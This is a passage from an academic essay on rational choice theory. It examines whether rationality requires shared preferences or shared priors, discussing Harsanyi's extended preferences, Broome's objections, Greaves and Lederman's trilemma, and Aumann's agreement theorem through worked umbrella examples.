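So all the axioms hold, whichever numbers we chose. The numbers could have put the outcomes in any order, so the axioms permit all n! strict orders of n outcomes, which is 6 for three outcomes and 3,628,800 for ten. Even Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, can satisfy the axioms with a utility of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

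Ruth's and Owen's walk is a small example with three outcomes: staying dry without an umbrella, carrying one, and getting wet. The table gives the middle outcome of each ranking a utility of 0.5 and keeps the chance of rain at 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home is then a lottery with a 0.7 chance of "dry" and a 0.3 chance of "wet".

| Ranking, from best to worst | Utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving | Choice |
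|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, carry, wet | 0.5 | 0.7 | Leaves it |
| Dry, wet, carry | 0 | 0.85 | Leaves it |
| Carry, dry, wet | 1 | 0.35 | Carries it |
| Carry, wet, dry | 1 | 0.15 | Carries it |
| Wet, dry, carry | 0 | 0.65 | Leaves it |
| Wet, carry, dry | 0.5 | 0.3 | Carries it |

None of these people breaks an axiom, though some of them are odd. The last one would most like to be soaked, but carries an umbrella because the day will probably be dry.

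The axioms also allow people who rank outcomes in the same order to disagree about gambles. Ruth and Owen both have the first ranking in the table, but carrying the umbrella is at 0.8 for her and 0.6 for him, and the axioms allow any number strictly between 0 and 1. Whenever two such people have different numbers, one will prefer carrying the umbrella and the other will prefer a gamble whose chance of the best outcome lies between their numbers. With n outcomes ranked strictly in the same order, two people agree about every gamble only if all n − 2 intermediate numbers match exactly.

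More generally, axioms like these could not have singled out one ranking because they refer to outcomes only by letters. If an ordering satisfies them, so does the ordering produced by swapping any two outcomes. Only complete indifference is unchanged by every such swap, so an axiom that favours staying dry over getting wet would have to mention one of them, or at least some feature that distinguishes them.

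### Money pumps

The usual argument that violating transitivity is irrational is called the money pump. Suppose Ruth prefers a red umbrella to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. She owns the green one. A trader offers her the blue one for her green one and a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a penny to exchange blue for red, and another to exchange red for green. She now has the umbrella she started with and three pence less, and the trader can repeat the trades.

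The argument assumes that she will pay something for each exchange she prefers, and that she considers each offer without looking ahead. If she foresaw the later offers, she might refuse the first one. Circular preferences also may not always involve a mistake. Sugden describes Cathy, who chooses f over g, g over h, and h over f because she hates regretting her choices. Tickets like these, for a draw in which red, white and blue are equally likely, could lead someone to choose as she does.

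| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| g | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| h | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Each ticket has the same chance of each prize, so anyone who maximises the expected utility of the prizes is indifferent between them. But suppose Cathy minds missing out on £20 more than twice as much as missing out on £10. If she chooses g over f, she risks missing out on £20 on blue, whereas if she chooses f she risks missing out on only £10, on red or white. So she takes f, and the same reasoning leads her to take g over h, and h over f.

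A defender of transitivity may say that "f when I could have had g" and "f when I could have had h" are different outcomes, as the polite man's slices of cake were. Sugden replies that distinguishing outcomes this way means giving up Savage's theorem, because the proof requires that an agent could face a choice between any two acts, and nobody could be offered a choice between f-instead-of-g and f-instead-of-h. His objection seems right about the proof, but it doesn't settle whether Cathy is being sensible.

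The money pump cannot be used against two people who simply want different things, whatever its force against Cathy. Suppose Ruth prefers tea to coffee, Owen prefers coffee to tea, and each has the wrong cup. A trader could charge each a penny to swap cups, but then both would have the drink they prefer and neither would pay to swap again. The trader who exploited Ruth's taste in umbrellas needed three of her own preferences to conflict. Owen's preferences could not complete a circle in hers, because he decides only which trades he himself will accept.

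### Consistency and its limits

Some philosophers and economists think the axioms demand too much of a rational agent. In another of Sugden's examples, Jane must choose between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She strongly wants the £15,000, but her chance of getting it is only 1 in 1,024, and she cannot say which option she prefers. Raising the certain sum to £10.01 doesn't help her decide, although she is sure she prefers £10.01 to £10. Her preferences violate transitivity if her indecision counts as indifference, and completeness if it doesn't.

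Sugden argues that a follower of Hume has no grounds for calling Jane irrational. She has no false beliefs, and if desires are simply facts about her psychology, then it is just another fact that hers do not settle the matter. He suggests justifying the axioms another way, by treating a choice as rational if the chooser's reasons determine it, and two choices as inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both. Completeness then looks like an ideal of having reasons for everything one does, and he leaves open whether anyone can attain it. His argument adds to the difficulty Millgram raised about means, because it implies that decision theorists cannot take the axioms from Hume even if they agree with him about ends.

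A defender of the shared-preference thesis objects instead that the axioms demand too little. Savage compared his axioms to the principles of logic and said he would use them to police his own decisions for consistency. The comparison is good, but it does not favour the standard reply. Two people who disagree about the temperature can each be logically consistent, but they cannot both be right. The same could be true of two people whose preferences differ.

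The theorem allows a fifth axiom to be added, for example that no rational agent prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Every agent who satisfied all five axioms would still have a utility function, but Hume's man would no longer count as rational. Enough further axioms of this kind would leave only one ordering, and the shared-preference thesis would be true by the new standard. A defender of these axioms would have to argue for each of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof supports neither side of that argument, because it concerns the internal structure of a single agent's ordering and not whether rationality requires anything more. The standard reply is compatible with the theorem but needs a separate argument.

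## Harsanyi, Kolm and Arrow on a preference common to everyone, from 1955

Once economists treated utility as a record of one person's preferences, they had no simple way to say that one person is better off than another. Edgeworth could compare Ruth's pleasure with Owen's because he thought of both as amounts of the same thing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives Ruth and Owen separate utility scales, with nothing to connect them. Several economists tried to connect such scales by arguing that everybody has the same preferences at a deep enough level. If they were right, something like the shared-preference thesis would be true of preferences between whole lives, even though people differ about umbrellas.

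### Comparing people by preferences alone

The economist John Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955. He begins by accepting that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived criticism from Pareto's followers. But he thought people could hardly do without comparing utilities between people. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines wanting to give a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. To choose, he has to compare how much each friend would gain. Utilitarians need such comparisons because they add up gains and losses. Other theories compare levels of utility instead, to identify who is worse off.

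Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why such comparisons are hard for "ordinalists". They hold that one option is better for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it, and that preferences are our only evidence about wellbeing. We can then learn from Ruth's and Owen's preferences what is better for each of them, but not which of them is worse off in the rain. Most ordinalists concluded that nobody can know this.

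Harsanyi's solution uses extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, each consisting of circumstances together with the personal characteristics of whoever lives it. Owen might prefer being soaked with his own tolerance of wet clothes to being soaked with Ruth's hatred of them. He has then compared her situation with his using only a preference. But if Ruth had the opposite preference, it would be arbitrary to treat his as the truth about which of them is worse off. So Harsanyi needed people's extended preferences to agree.

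He needed this agreement for his defence of utilitarianism in particular. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the defence. An observer ranks social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of turning out to be each of the n people in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and, when imagining Owen's life, ranks Owen's options as Owen does. If all observers also have the same extended preferences, they all rank an arrangement x by the average utility

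w(x) = (1/n) Σ uⱼ(x),

where uⱼ is the utility function of person j. Without that agreement, Mongin shows, each observer i has only a formula of their own,

wᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ uᵢⱼ(x),

where uᵢⱼ is the scale on which observer i puts person j.

Ruth and Owen have one umbrella between them, and it is certain to rain. On the scales used earlier, carrying it is worth 8 to either of them, and getting wet is worth 0 to Ruth and 5 to Owen. An observer who uses these numbers unchanged gives the umbrella to Ruth, because the average is then 6.5, compared with 4 if Owen gets it. Another observer multiplies all of Owen's numbers by 3. The average is then 11.5 if Ruth gets the umbrella and 12 if Owen does, so this observer gives it to Owen. The observers disagree even though both respect everything that Ruth and Owen prefer for themselves.

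The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar defence in 1945. As Mongin reconstructs it, Vickrey's conclusion follows only if everyone has the same preferences over gambles for income, which is plainly false. Harsanyi lets people differ about gambles and everything else in ordinary life, and assumes only that they agree about extended alternatives.

### The argument from causes

Harsanyi gave an early version of his argument for this agreement in 1955 and a fuller one in 1977. Broome sets out the argument roughly as follows.

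1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes, education and experience.
2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. So a single function, with a complete list of causes as one of its inputs, describes everybody's preferences.
3. The causes can themselves be part of what people have preferences about. People care, for example, about how well educated they are.
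4. If the description of each life includes everything that makes people's preferences differ, nothing remains that could make them rank these lives differently. So everyone has the same extended preferences.

Harsanyi writes V(A, R) for the utility that someone with psychological characteristics R would get from circumstances A. Since R accounts for every difference between people's utility functions, he says, V must be the same for everyone. He admits that nobody knows V well. He might never find out, for example, whether admirers of some esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he regards this as ignorance of psychology, and he thinks a comparison of people's utilities can be mistaken without being meaningless.

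The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm turned the idea into a general method in 1972, in a passage that Broome quotes. If two people's preferences seem to differ, something about the people must explain the difference. Kolm proposes treating whatever explains it as part of the object of their preferences, so that it no longer helps to determine them. Once we have done this for every difference between the members of a society, they all have the same "fundamental preference".

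In 1977 the economist Kenneth Arrow applied the same idea to wine. He counted the ability to enjoy wine and tell one from another as a good, alongside the wine itself, and suggested that people would all have the same utility function if the list of goods were complete. (George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that tastes barely differ in the first place.)

Arrow's example is persuasive up to a point. Suppose Ruth has a trained palate and prefers wine to beer, while Owen has an untrained one and prefers beer to wine. They could quite plausibly still agree that wine is better for someone with a trained palate and beer for someone without one. But a common extended preference also requires them to agree on whether wine with a trained palate is better than beer with an untrained one. Their agreement about what suits each palate doesn't settle this, because Ruth may think refinement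 is worth having while Owen would rather be someone who enjoys cheap drinks.

### Broome's reply

Broome thinks that the argument confuses two roles that one variable can play. He starts with someone whose preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on their age (t):

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort and excitement are object variables, which stand for what the person is choosing between. Age is a causal variable, which determines how much weight each of them gets. At 20 excitement has four times the weight of comfort, and at 80 comfort has four times the weight of excitement. With natural logarithms, a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement scores 3.77 at age 20 and 4.01 at age 80, which might suggest that the person would rather be old. But dividing the function by t/100 gives

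V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, V ranks combinations of comfort and excitement the same way U does, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Yet V gives the same life 18.85 at age 20 and 5.02 at age 80. Neither function contains information about whether the person likes being old.

More generally, if x stands for the objects of preference and φ for their causes, two functions represent the same preferences with the same causes if and only if

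V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ),

where f increases in its first argument. Since f can stretch the scale differently for each value of φ, comparing scores across different values of φ is meaningless. A semicolon separates the two kinds of variable, and Broome's advice is never to read it as a comma.

The economist Menahem Yaari made this mistake in 1978 when modelling addiction. In Broome's simplified version, a drinker's utility on the second day is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of whisky on the two days and b₂ is the second day's bread. Yaari assumed that whatever raises a person's utility on one day, without lowering it on another, is good for them. If the drinker has 3 units of whisky and 4 of bread on the second day, increasing the first day's whisky from 1 unit to 2 raises this utility from 7 to 10. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents the same second-day preferences, and the same increase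 lowers it from 7 to 5. Broome adds that Yaari avoided the error in later work.

The mistake is harder to see when one thing is both a cause and an object of preference. Comfort might be addictive, so that the weight a person gives it depends on the amount they already have, which Broome calls cₕ:

U(c, e; cₕ) = (cₕ/100) log c + (1 − cₕ/100) log e.

Someone living with 60 units of comfort prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If they found themselves with 40 units of comfort, their preference would reverse. It is tempting to look for an overall ranking by letting c do both jobs:

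W(c, e) = (c/100) log c + (1 − c/100) log e.

But the other version of the function, V, represents the same preferences and the same causes, and treating it in the same way gives

W′(c, e) = log c + (100/c − 1) log e.

The function W assigns 4.15 to 70 units of comfort with 50 of excitement and 3.93 to 40 units of comfort with 60 of excitement, so it ranks the first combination higher. W′ assigns them 5.93 and 9.83, so it ranks the second higher. Broome concludes that neither function represents an overall ranking, because the two are equally good candidates and contradict each other.

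In this case, a person living in either situation would choose as W says. But W fails in other cases, as the second row of this table shows, so it isn't simply the right one.

| Comfort and excitement | W | W′ | Choice of a person living in either situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 50) or (40, 60) | 4.15 or 3.93 | 5.93 or 9.83 | (70, 50) |
| (90, 10) or (80, 40) | 4.28 or 4.24 | 4.76 or 5.30 | (80, 40) |

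Someone with 90 units of comfort would rather have 80 and much more excitement, and someone who already has 80 would not go back to 90. W still ranks (90, 10) first. It compares a score on the scale of a person with 90 units of comfort with a score on the scale of a person with 80, but these scales have no common unit. Extended preferences were supposed to supply a common unit, so an argument for them can't assume that one exists.

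Harsanyi's argument has the same flaw. The function that describes everyone's extended preferences is U(x, χ; φ), where x is a person's conditions of life, χ the personal characteristics they contemplate having, and φ the causes that have actually formed them. Broome agrees that this function is the same for everybody, but it contains a different ranking of lives for each value of φ. Similarly, "people like best the food they grew up with" could be a single law true of everyone, yet it would predict that people disagree about food.

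Kolm seems to have thought that contemplating a cause as an object of preference frees people from its influence. Broome calls this "a fantasy" and offers himself as an example. He prefers the life of an academic, with an academic's character, to the life of a financial adviser, with an adviser's character. He knows that he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he actually has. He expects that an adviser would prefer the opposite.

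This seems decisive against step 4 of the argument, even if psychology is as deterministic as Harsanyi supposed.

Mongin reports that Kolm was not persuaded when he replied in 1994, and reaches Broome's conclusion with a different argument. Mongin argues that V measures how much satisfaction a person gets. Two observers who knew all of psychology would make the same prediction about which of two lives brings more satisfaction, but neither would have to prefer that life. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker would rather be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried. Both men fully understand the two lives, including the tastes that go with them, but rank the lives in opposite ways.

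Mongin also thinks that Kolm, and Arrow in his earlier work, were really asking who is better off, not what anyone prefers. If wellbeing is objective, everyone might give the same answer. They would then share a belief about wellbeing, and a further argument would be needed to get from that to a shared preference.

### Whether informed preferences between lives must coincide

Broome finds a second argument for agreement interwoven with the first in Harsanyi's book, and thinks that Arrow used it too.

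1. If Ruth had every one of Owen's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. So how good his life would be for her is simply how good it is for him.
2. The same is true of anyone else who imagines living Owen's life. So if his life would be better for Ruth than some other life, it would be better for everyone.
3. People are better off with one life than with another exactly when they prefer it.
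4. So everyone has the same preferences between lives.

This argument doesn't mention causes, so the semicolon doesn't answer it. Broome accepts the first two steps and questions the third. One reason to believe the third step is that wellbeing consists in getting what we prefer. But then Ruth's preference for being Owen over being the banker would make Owen better off than the banker, and her preferences can hardly do that. The other reason is that people generally prefer what is better for them. Since people make mistakes, this supports the third step only for rational and well-informed preferences, as Harsanyi and Arrow both recognised. The conclusion then becomes that rational, well-informed people have the same preferences between lives.

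This is much closer to the shared-preference thesis than anything the causal argument could have established. Broome still finds it implausible. He values adding to knowledge and the financial adviser values an opulent life, and he doubts that either is irrational, ill-informed or objectively wrong. He says that lives contain different sorts of goods, and that no objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of another. He suspects that the other side assumes each life contains a definite quantity of a single good, such as happiness.

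The argument is much stronger if lives are measured on a single scale. If pleasure were the only good, and the academic's life contained 50 units of it and the adviser's 60, then anyone who thought the academic's life better would have measured badly, like Socrates' drinker. Broome doesn't claim to have refuted this view, and his example won't convince someone who already holds it. But it is a theory of what makes lives good that doesn't come from anyone's preferences, and Harsanyi had hoped to do without one. Broome himself is sure that some lives are objectively better than others, which allows a good deal of agreement among well-informed people, though not a complete common ranking.

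He is equally sure that we can compare different people's wellbeing, and concludes that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that we should reject ordinalism because it conflicts with such comparisons.

### What it means to prefer being someone else

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Adler doubts that people can have extended preferences of the kind Harsanyi described. He imagines asking Sue Dean, born in 1980, whether she would rather have Cleopatra's life or Shakespeare's. On Harsanyi's account, she has to imagine having all of Cleopatra's attributes and then all of Shakespeare's. But if people could not have been born at a very different time, Sue Dean could not have ruled ancient Egypt or written *Hamlet*, so she is comparing two impossibilities. She might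 also prefer one of the lives for moral reasons unrelated to how well it goes for the person living it.

Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. His spectators rank lives out of concern for the people who live them, and don't have to imagine becoming those people. He keeps Harsanyi's project but gives up the assumption that spectators share a common preference, and draws comparisons of wellbeing from many spectators with different rankings.

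In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman object that what Adler calls a preference is really a belief about wellbeing. On their reading, if a woman called Makena "prefers" being herself and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish, she believes that she would be better off than he would. Such a belief can't show that wellbeing depends on preferences alone.

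Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences as a kind of self-locating preference. David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume and still think "I am Hume". Makena can likewise prefer being Laurence without wanting the impossible state of affairs in which Makena and Laurence are one person. She can have this preference while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that they will stay sick. Greaves and Lederman represent such preferences as rankings of "centred worlds", each a possible world together with a person in it. When Makena simply prefers meat to fish, she is comparing two centred worlds that both have her at the centre.

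### The trilemma

If extended preferences make sense but people don't share them, a theorist has to combine them into one ranking of wellbeing. Greaves and Lederman show how this can go wrong. Suppose Ruth and Owen would both rather live in town than in the country, but each thinks the other's temperament is much better suited to the country.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
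| Ruth's ranking | Being Owen in the country | Being Ruth in town | Being Ruth in the country | Being Owen in town |
| Owen's ranking | Being Ruth in the country | Being Owen in town | Being Owen in the country | Being Ruth in town |

Each ranking is consistent. But a ranking of wellbeing that respects both people's preferences about their own lives has to put Ruth in town above Ruth in the country, and Owen in town above Owen in the country. If it also respects what they agree on, it has to put Ruth in the country above Owen in town, and Owen in the country above Ruth in town. These requirements form a circle, so no consistent ranking can meet all four.

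The obvious solution is to require everyone to rank the options within Owen's life as Owen does, and those within Ruth's life as Ruth does. Harsanyi assumed this and called it the principle of acceptance. Greaves and Lederman think rational people can violate it. They describe Olga, who values intellectual achievement so much more than money that she would rather be an academic who wants to be a banker than a banker who is glad to be one.

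If theorists allow preferences like Olga's, their ranking of wellbeing will sometimes conflict with what people prefer for themselves, even though the ranking was supposed to be built from those preferences.

They could instead require that rational, informed people never disagree with the facts about which lives are better, but let them differ where there is no such fact. This preserves the principle of acceptance, but it also makes two people's lives incomparable whenever any two rational, informed people rank them in opposite ways. If even one person rationally thought education made a life worse, a life with more education could not be better than, or even as good as, another person's otherwise identical life. Greaves and Lederman expect that in a population the size of a country, someone would disagree about almost every such pair, so hardly any lives could be compared.

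The remaining possibility is to require that rational, informed preferences exactly match the facts about which lives are better. All such preferences then coincide, as Harsanyi wanted. But those facts are supposed to depend on rational preferences, so the account is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational agents believe it, while counting agents as rational only if their beliefs about arithmetic are true. This version yields a form of the shared-preference thesis, but only by making agreement part of the definition of "rational". It gives Olga no reason to change her mind that she could recognise before accepting that definition.

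Combining different people's extended preferences is difficult even apart from the trilemma. Greaves and Lederman's companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, describes a problem related to Arrow's theorem, which says that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

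Greaves and Lederman suggest two other ways to compare people, neither of which needs a common preference. One treats the strength of a person's desires as a basic fact that can be compared between people. The other compares where options fall in each person's own ranking, so two people who both get their third choice are equally well off. The second proposal awkwardly counts the two travellers as equally well off if they both go to Cardiff, even though one ranks it first because he loves it and the other because it is the least bad place on the list.

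## Why game theory assumed shared beliefs but not shared tastes, from 1967

Harsanyi argued that people share preferences between whole lives, and he made a similar argument about belief. He thought that rational people who had always received exactly the same information would assign the same probabilities. Game theorists made this a standard assumption but continued to let people's tastes differ without limit.

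### A lottery before the game

Game theory studies situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose Ruth and Owen are bargaining over an umbrella. Ruth doesn't know how much Owen minds getting wet, so she needs a belief about it. Her best offer also depends on what he believes about her, on what he believes she believes about him, and so on without end.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, handled this regress by treating the game as if it began with a lottery that settles everything the players are unsure about, including one another's utility functions. Each player learns only part of the result, but Harsanyi assumed that they all know the lottery's probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that Ruth and Owen both hate getting wet, a 0.4 chance that neither much minds, and a 0.1 chance of each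 mixed case. If Ruth hates it, she puts the chance that Owen does too at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If she doesn't much mind, she puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Anyone who knows the lottery's probabilities can work out what Ruth would believe in each case, and what Owen would believe about her beliefs.

Harsanyi called a game "consistent" if a single probability distribution could produce all the players' probabilities in this way. He extended his theory to inconsistent games, but recommended using a consistent model unless there was a special reason not to.

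The assumption that players have the same prior distribution became known as the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine. It holds that agents' probabilities differ only because their information differs. This is the shared-preference thesis with probabilities in place of preferences. But Harsanyi's players share only their prior, and the theorist can put any utility functions into the lottery.

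The philosopher and economist Cyril Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this argument closely resembles Harsanyi's case for common extended preferences. In both, Harsanyi identified what makes people differ (their information or their personal characteristics) and concluded that people would agree if they had the same information or characteristics. Broome's objection suggests a possible gap in the argument for common priors too, since genes or upbringing might give two people different priors without making either one the correct prior. So Harsanyi also needs the claim that only differences in information should make rational people's probabilities differ.

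### The agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability someone assigns after receiving their information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different information and never tell each other what it is.

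In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4. Ruth can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Owen can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. Each estimates the probability of the event {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Ruth's posterior is 1/2, because one of her two remaining states is in the event. Owen's is 1/3.

Suppose that they announce these numbers to each other.

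1. Ruth says 1/2. Owen learns nothing, because she would have said the same if she had been considering 3 and 4.
2. Owen says 1/3. This makes it common knowledge that the state is not 4, since he would then have said 1.
3. Ruth says 1/2 again. If she had been considering 3 and 4, she would now know that the state was 3 and would have said 0. So Owen learns that it is 1 or 2.
4. Owen now says 1/2 as well.

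Neither of them ever mentions a state. Aumann uses the example to show why the theorem requires common knowledge. Before either speaks, Ruth knows that Owen's posterior is 1/3, and Owen knows that hers is 1/2, yet they disagree. But Owen doesn't know that Ruth knows his posterior. For all he knows, the state is 3, in which case she would be unsure whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

The proof is short. Let C be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them, and E the event they are interested in. Ruth's information divides C into sets of states that she cannot tell apart. Her posterior for E must be the same number, r, in every one of these sets, or it would not be common knowledge. Adding the sets together gives

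P(E and C) = r × P(C).

If Owen's posterior is s, the same reasoning gives P(E and C) = s × P(C), so r = s. In the example, C has shrunk to {1, 2} by the end of the conversation, and half of it lies in E.

This argument works only if P is the same function in both equations. If Ruth and Owen began with different priors, they could tell each other everything they knew and still disagree. They must also have common knowledge of the prior and of how each revises it, which is a stronger assumption than that the same evidence supports the same beliefs. Aumann regards this as part of what it means to describe the states of the world completely.

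He gives a more ordinary example, a coin of unknown bias. Ruth and Owen start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ruth gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Owen gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed, a figure of 2/3 could also have come from three heads in four tosses. They might then have to exchange revised figures repeatedly before they agreed.

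Nothing similar happens with tastes. Owen gets evidence about the coin when Ruth says that the chance of heads is 2/3, but when she says how much she hates wet clothes, he learns only about her. Her hatred of wet clothes and his indifference to them can be common knowledge without giving either of them a reason to change. A version of the theorem for tastes would have to assume that people begin with the same tastes and differ only in what they have learned, and a defender of the standard reply would not grant that assumption.

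Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, and that this might count as evidence against common priors. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic mistake in reasoning.

### Expert advice about rain and about taste

In Savage's 1954 theory, each agent has their own probabilities and utilities. Aumann (1987) asked in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* why economists had accepted personal utilities but not, in practice, personal probabilities. He found common priors in work on auctions, insurance, bargaining, bankruptcy and much else.

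His main answer was that tastes are inherently personal. He thought it would be silly to talk about unbiased tastes, but people do try to make unbiased estimates of probability, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. He added that one "cannot sensibly ask for expert advice on what one's tastes should be", but can ask for it on probabilities.

He also had a practical reason. In the following game, Ruth chooses a row, Owen chooses a column, and Owen pays Ruth the amount shown. (She pays him if it is negative.)

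| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ruth can guarantee herself at least 1 by choosing the top row, and Owen can limit his loss to 1 by choosing the left column. If they have a common prior and it is common knowledge that both maximise expected utility, they will make these choices. But suppose each of them avoids those options, and Ruth thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they will land on a 9 rather than a −9, while Owen thinks the chance is only 1/3. Ruth expects to win (2/3 × 9) − (1/3 × 9) = 3. Owen's calculation is the same with the signs reversed, so he also expects to win 3. Neither can expect to do better by switching. Aumann thought that results like this hide the conflict of interests that game theorists want to study.

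The expert test describes ordinary practice quite well. Ruth may adopt a forecaster's figure for the chance of rain, but she would not expect the forecaster to tell her how much to mind it. Some apparent counterexamples are easy to answer. A patient who asks a doctor which treatment to prefer mostly wants facts about what the treatments would do, including how they would feel, and learning these may leave the patient's final preferences unchanged.

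Other cases are harder for Aumann. Someone who wants to learn to like better wine may ask an expert which of two bottles is better, rather than which they would enjoy. Hume thought some people were qualified to judge such things. People also ask friends or priests whether they care too much about money. These requests seem sensible, even if nobody is qualified to answer them. Whether anyone is qualified depends on whether final preferences can be mistaken, which is the question in dispute. Socrates thought that choosing well was a skill like measurement, and he would have said that people needed experts on what to want.

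The test also gives weaker support for shared beliefs than it seems to. Ruth trusts the forecaster because the forecaster has seen more data and knows how similar days turned out. This shows that probabilities should respond to information, which people with different priors can accept. Suppose instead that two forecasters have identical data and make no errors, but one says 0.3 and the other 0.5 because they started from different priors. Ruth could ask a third forecaster, but that forecaster would have a prior too. Expert advice can't settle which forecast she should accept unless some priors are better than others, and the common prior assumption was supposed to establish that.

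So the test shows that people treat questions of belief and taste differently, but gives little independent reason to think they are right to do so.

### Whether rationality requires a common prior

Aumann also argued from rationality, saying there was "no rational basis" for people who had always been fed the same information to hold different probabilities. The economist Stephen Morris took up Aumann's question in almost the same words in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). According to Hédoin, Morris found that most defences of the assumption were pragmatic. One was that if priors could differ, economists could explain anything by choosing suitable priors.

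Hédoin replies that economists can also explain a great deal by choosing suitable preferences, and this has not led them to assume that everyone has the same preferences. He calls it arbitrary to treat beliefs differently. The fear that "anything can happen" without common priors may also be exaggerated. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting that claim, and looks for results that hold when priors differ. Aumann's game shows that theorists would still lose some sharp predictions, but the usefulness of an assumption doesn't make it a requirement of reason.

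The economist Faruk Gul criticised Aumann in 1998, in an essay reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). He distinguished two ways of understanding the prior. It may describe beliefs that the players really held before they learned different things. But then it is a substantial claim that they all held the same beliefs, and Savage's theory gives no reason to expect it. Or the prior may be only a device for describing what the players now believe about the world and each other, in which case, Gul argued, it is hard to say what the assumption that they share a prior means. Ruth has always hated getting wet, and there was never a time when a lottery had yet to settle whether she would. She has a belief about Owen now, but it isn't clear that she ever had the prior belief from which Harsanyi would derive it.

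Aumann replied in the same year. As Hédoin reports the exchange, he described a model in which players learn new information, and made two assumptions about it:

1. Players with the same information have the same probabilities.
2. When players learn something, they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for taking account of new evidence.

These imply that the players have a common prior. Aumann said that the earlier stage could be hypothetical, because arguments from axioms often depend on situations that never occurred. If people did begin with different beliefs, it must have been because they already had different information, and one could imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed.

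This answers Gul's complaint that the prior stage may never have existed, but it does little to show that rational people must share a prior. Hédoin calls the reply tautological, since the first assumption is already that only information can make probabilities differ. Someone who thinks two rational people could interpret the same evidence differently will reject that assumption. Hédoin also thinks it is easy to find people who seem to have the same information and still disagree, such as people who bet on sport.

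Other theorists gave the assumption a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier stage. In models with finitely many states, players have a common prior exactly when there is no bet between them for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. This is a condition on present beliefs, so Ruth and Owen could satisfy it without ever having been ignorant of their own tastes. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) developed such conditions in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, in answer to doubts like Gul's, and Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet later gave a criterion for showing that two agents who exchange probabilities have no common prior. But giving the assumption a clear meaning doesn't make it a requirement of rationality. Dekel and Gul argue in their survey, *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, that even good reasons for assuming a commonly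 known model would not justify assuming that the players have a prior over its states.

The most direct argument for common priors, which Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg make in *Common Priors*, is that it would be very strange if rational beliefs could depend on seemingly arbitrary starting features of an agent. This has some force. If Ruth thinks a new medicine is probably safe, but would have thought the opposite on the same evidence if she had been born with a slightly different brain, she may well wonder why she should trust her opinion.

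But if it is strange for a rational agent's beliefs to depend on an arbitrary starting point, it seems strange for its final preferences to depend on one too. Anyone who accepts the argument about beliefs but rejects it about preferences has to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is Hume's, that beliefs represent the world and preferences do not. This explains why evidence should change beliefs, but it doesn't clearly explain why people should agree before they have any evidence, when there is nothing yet for their beliefs to fit.

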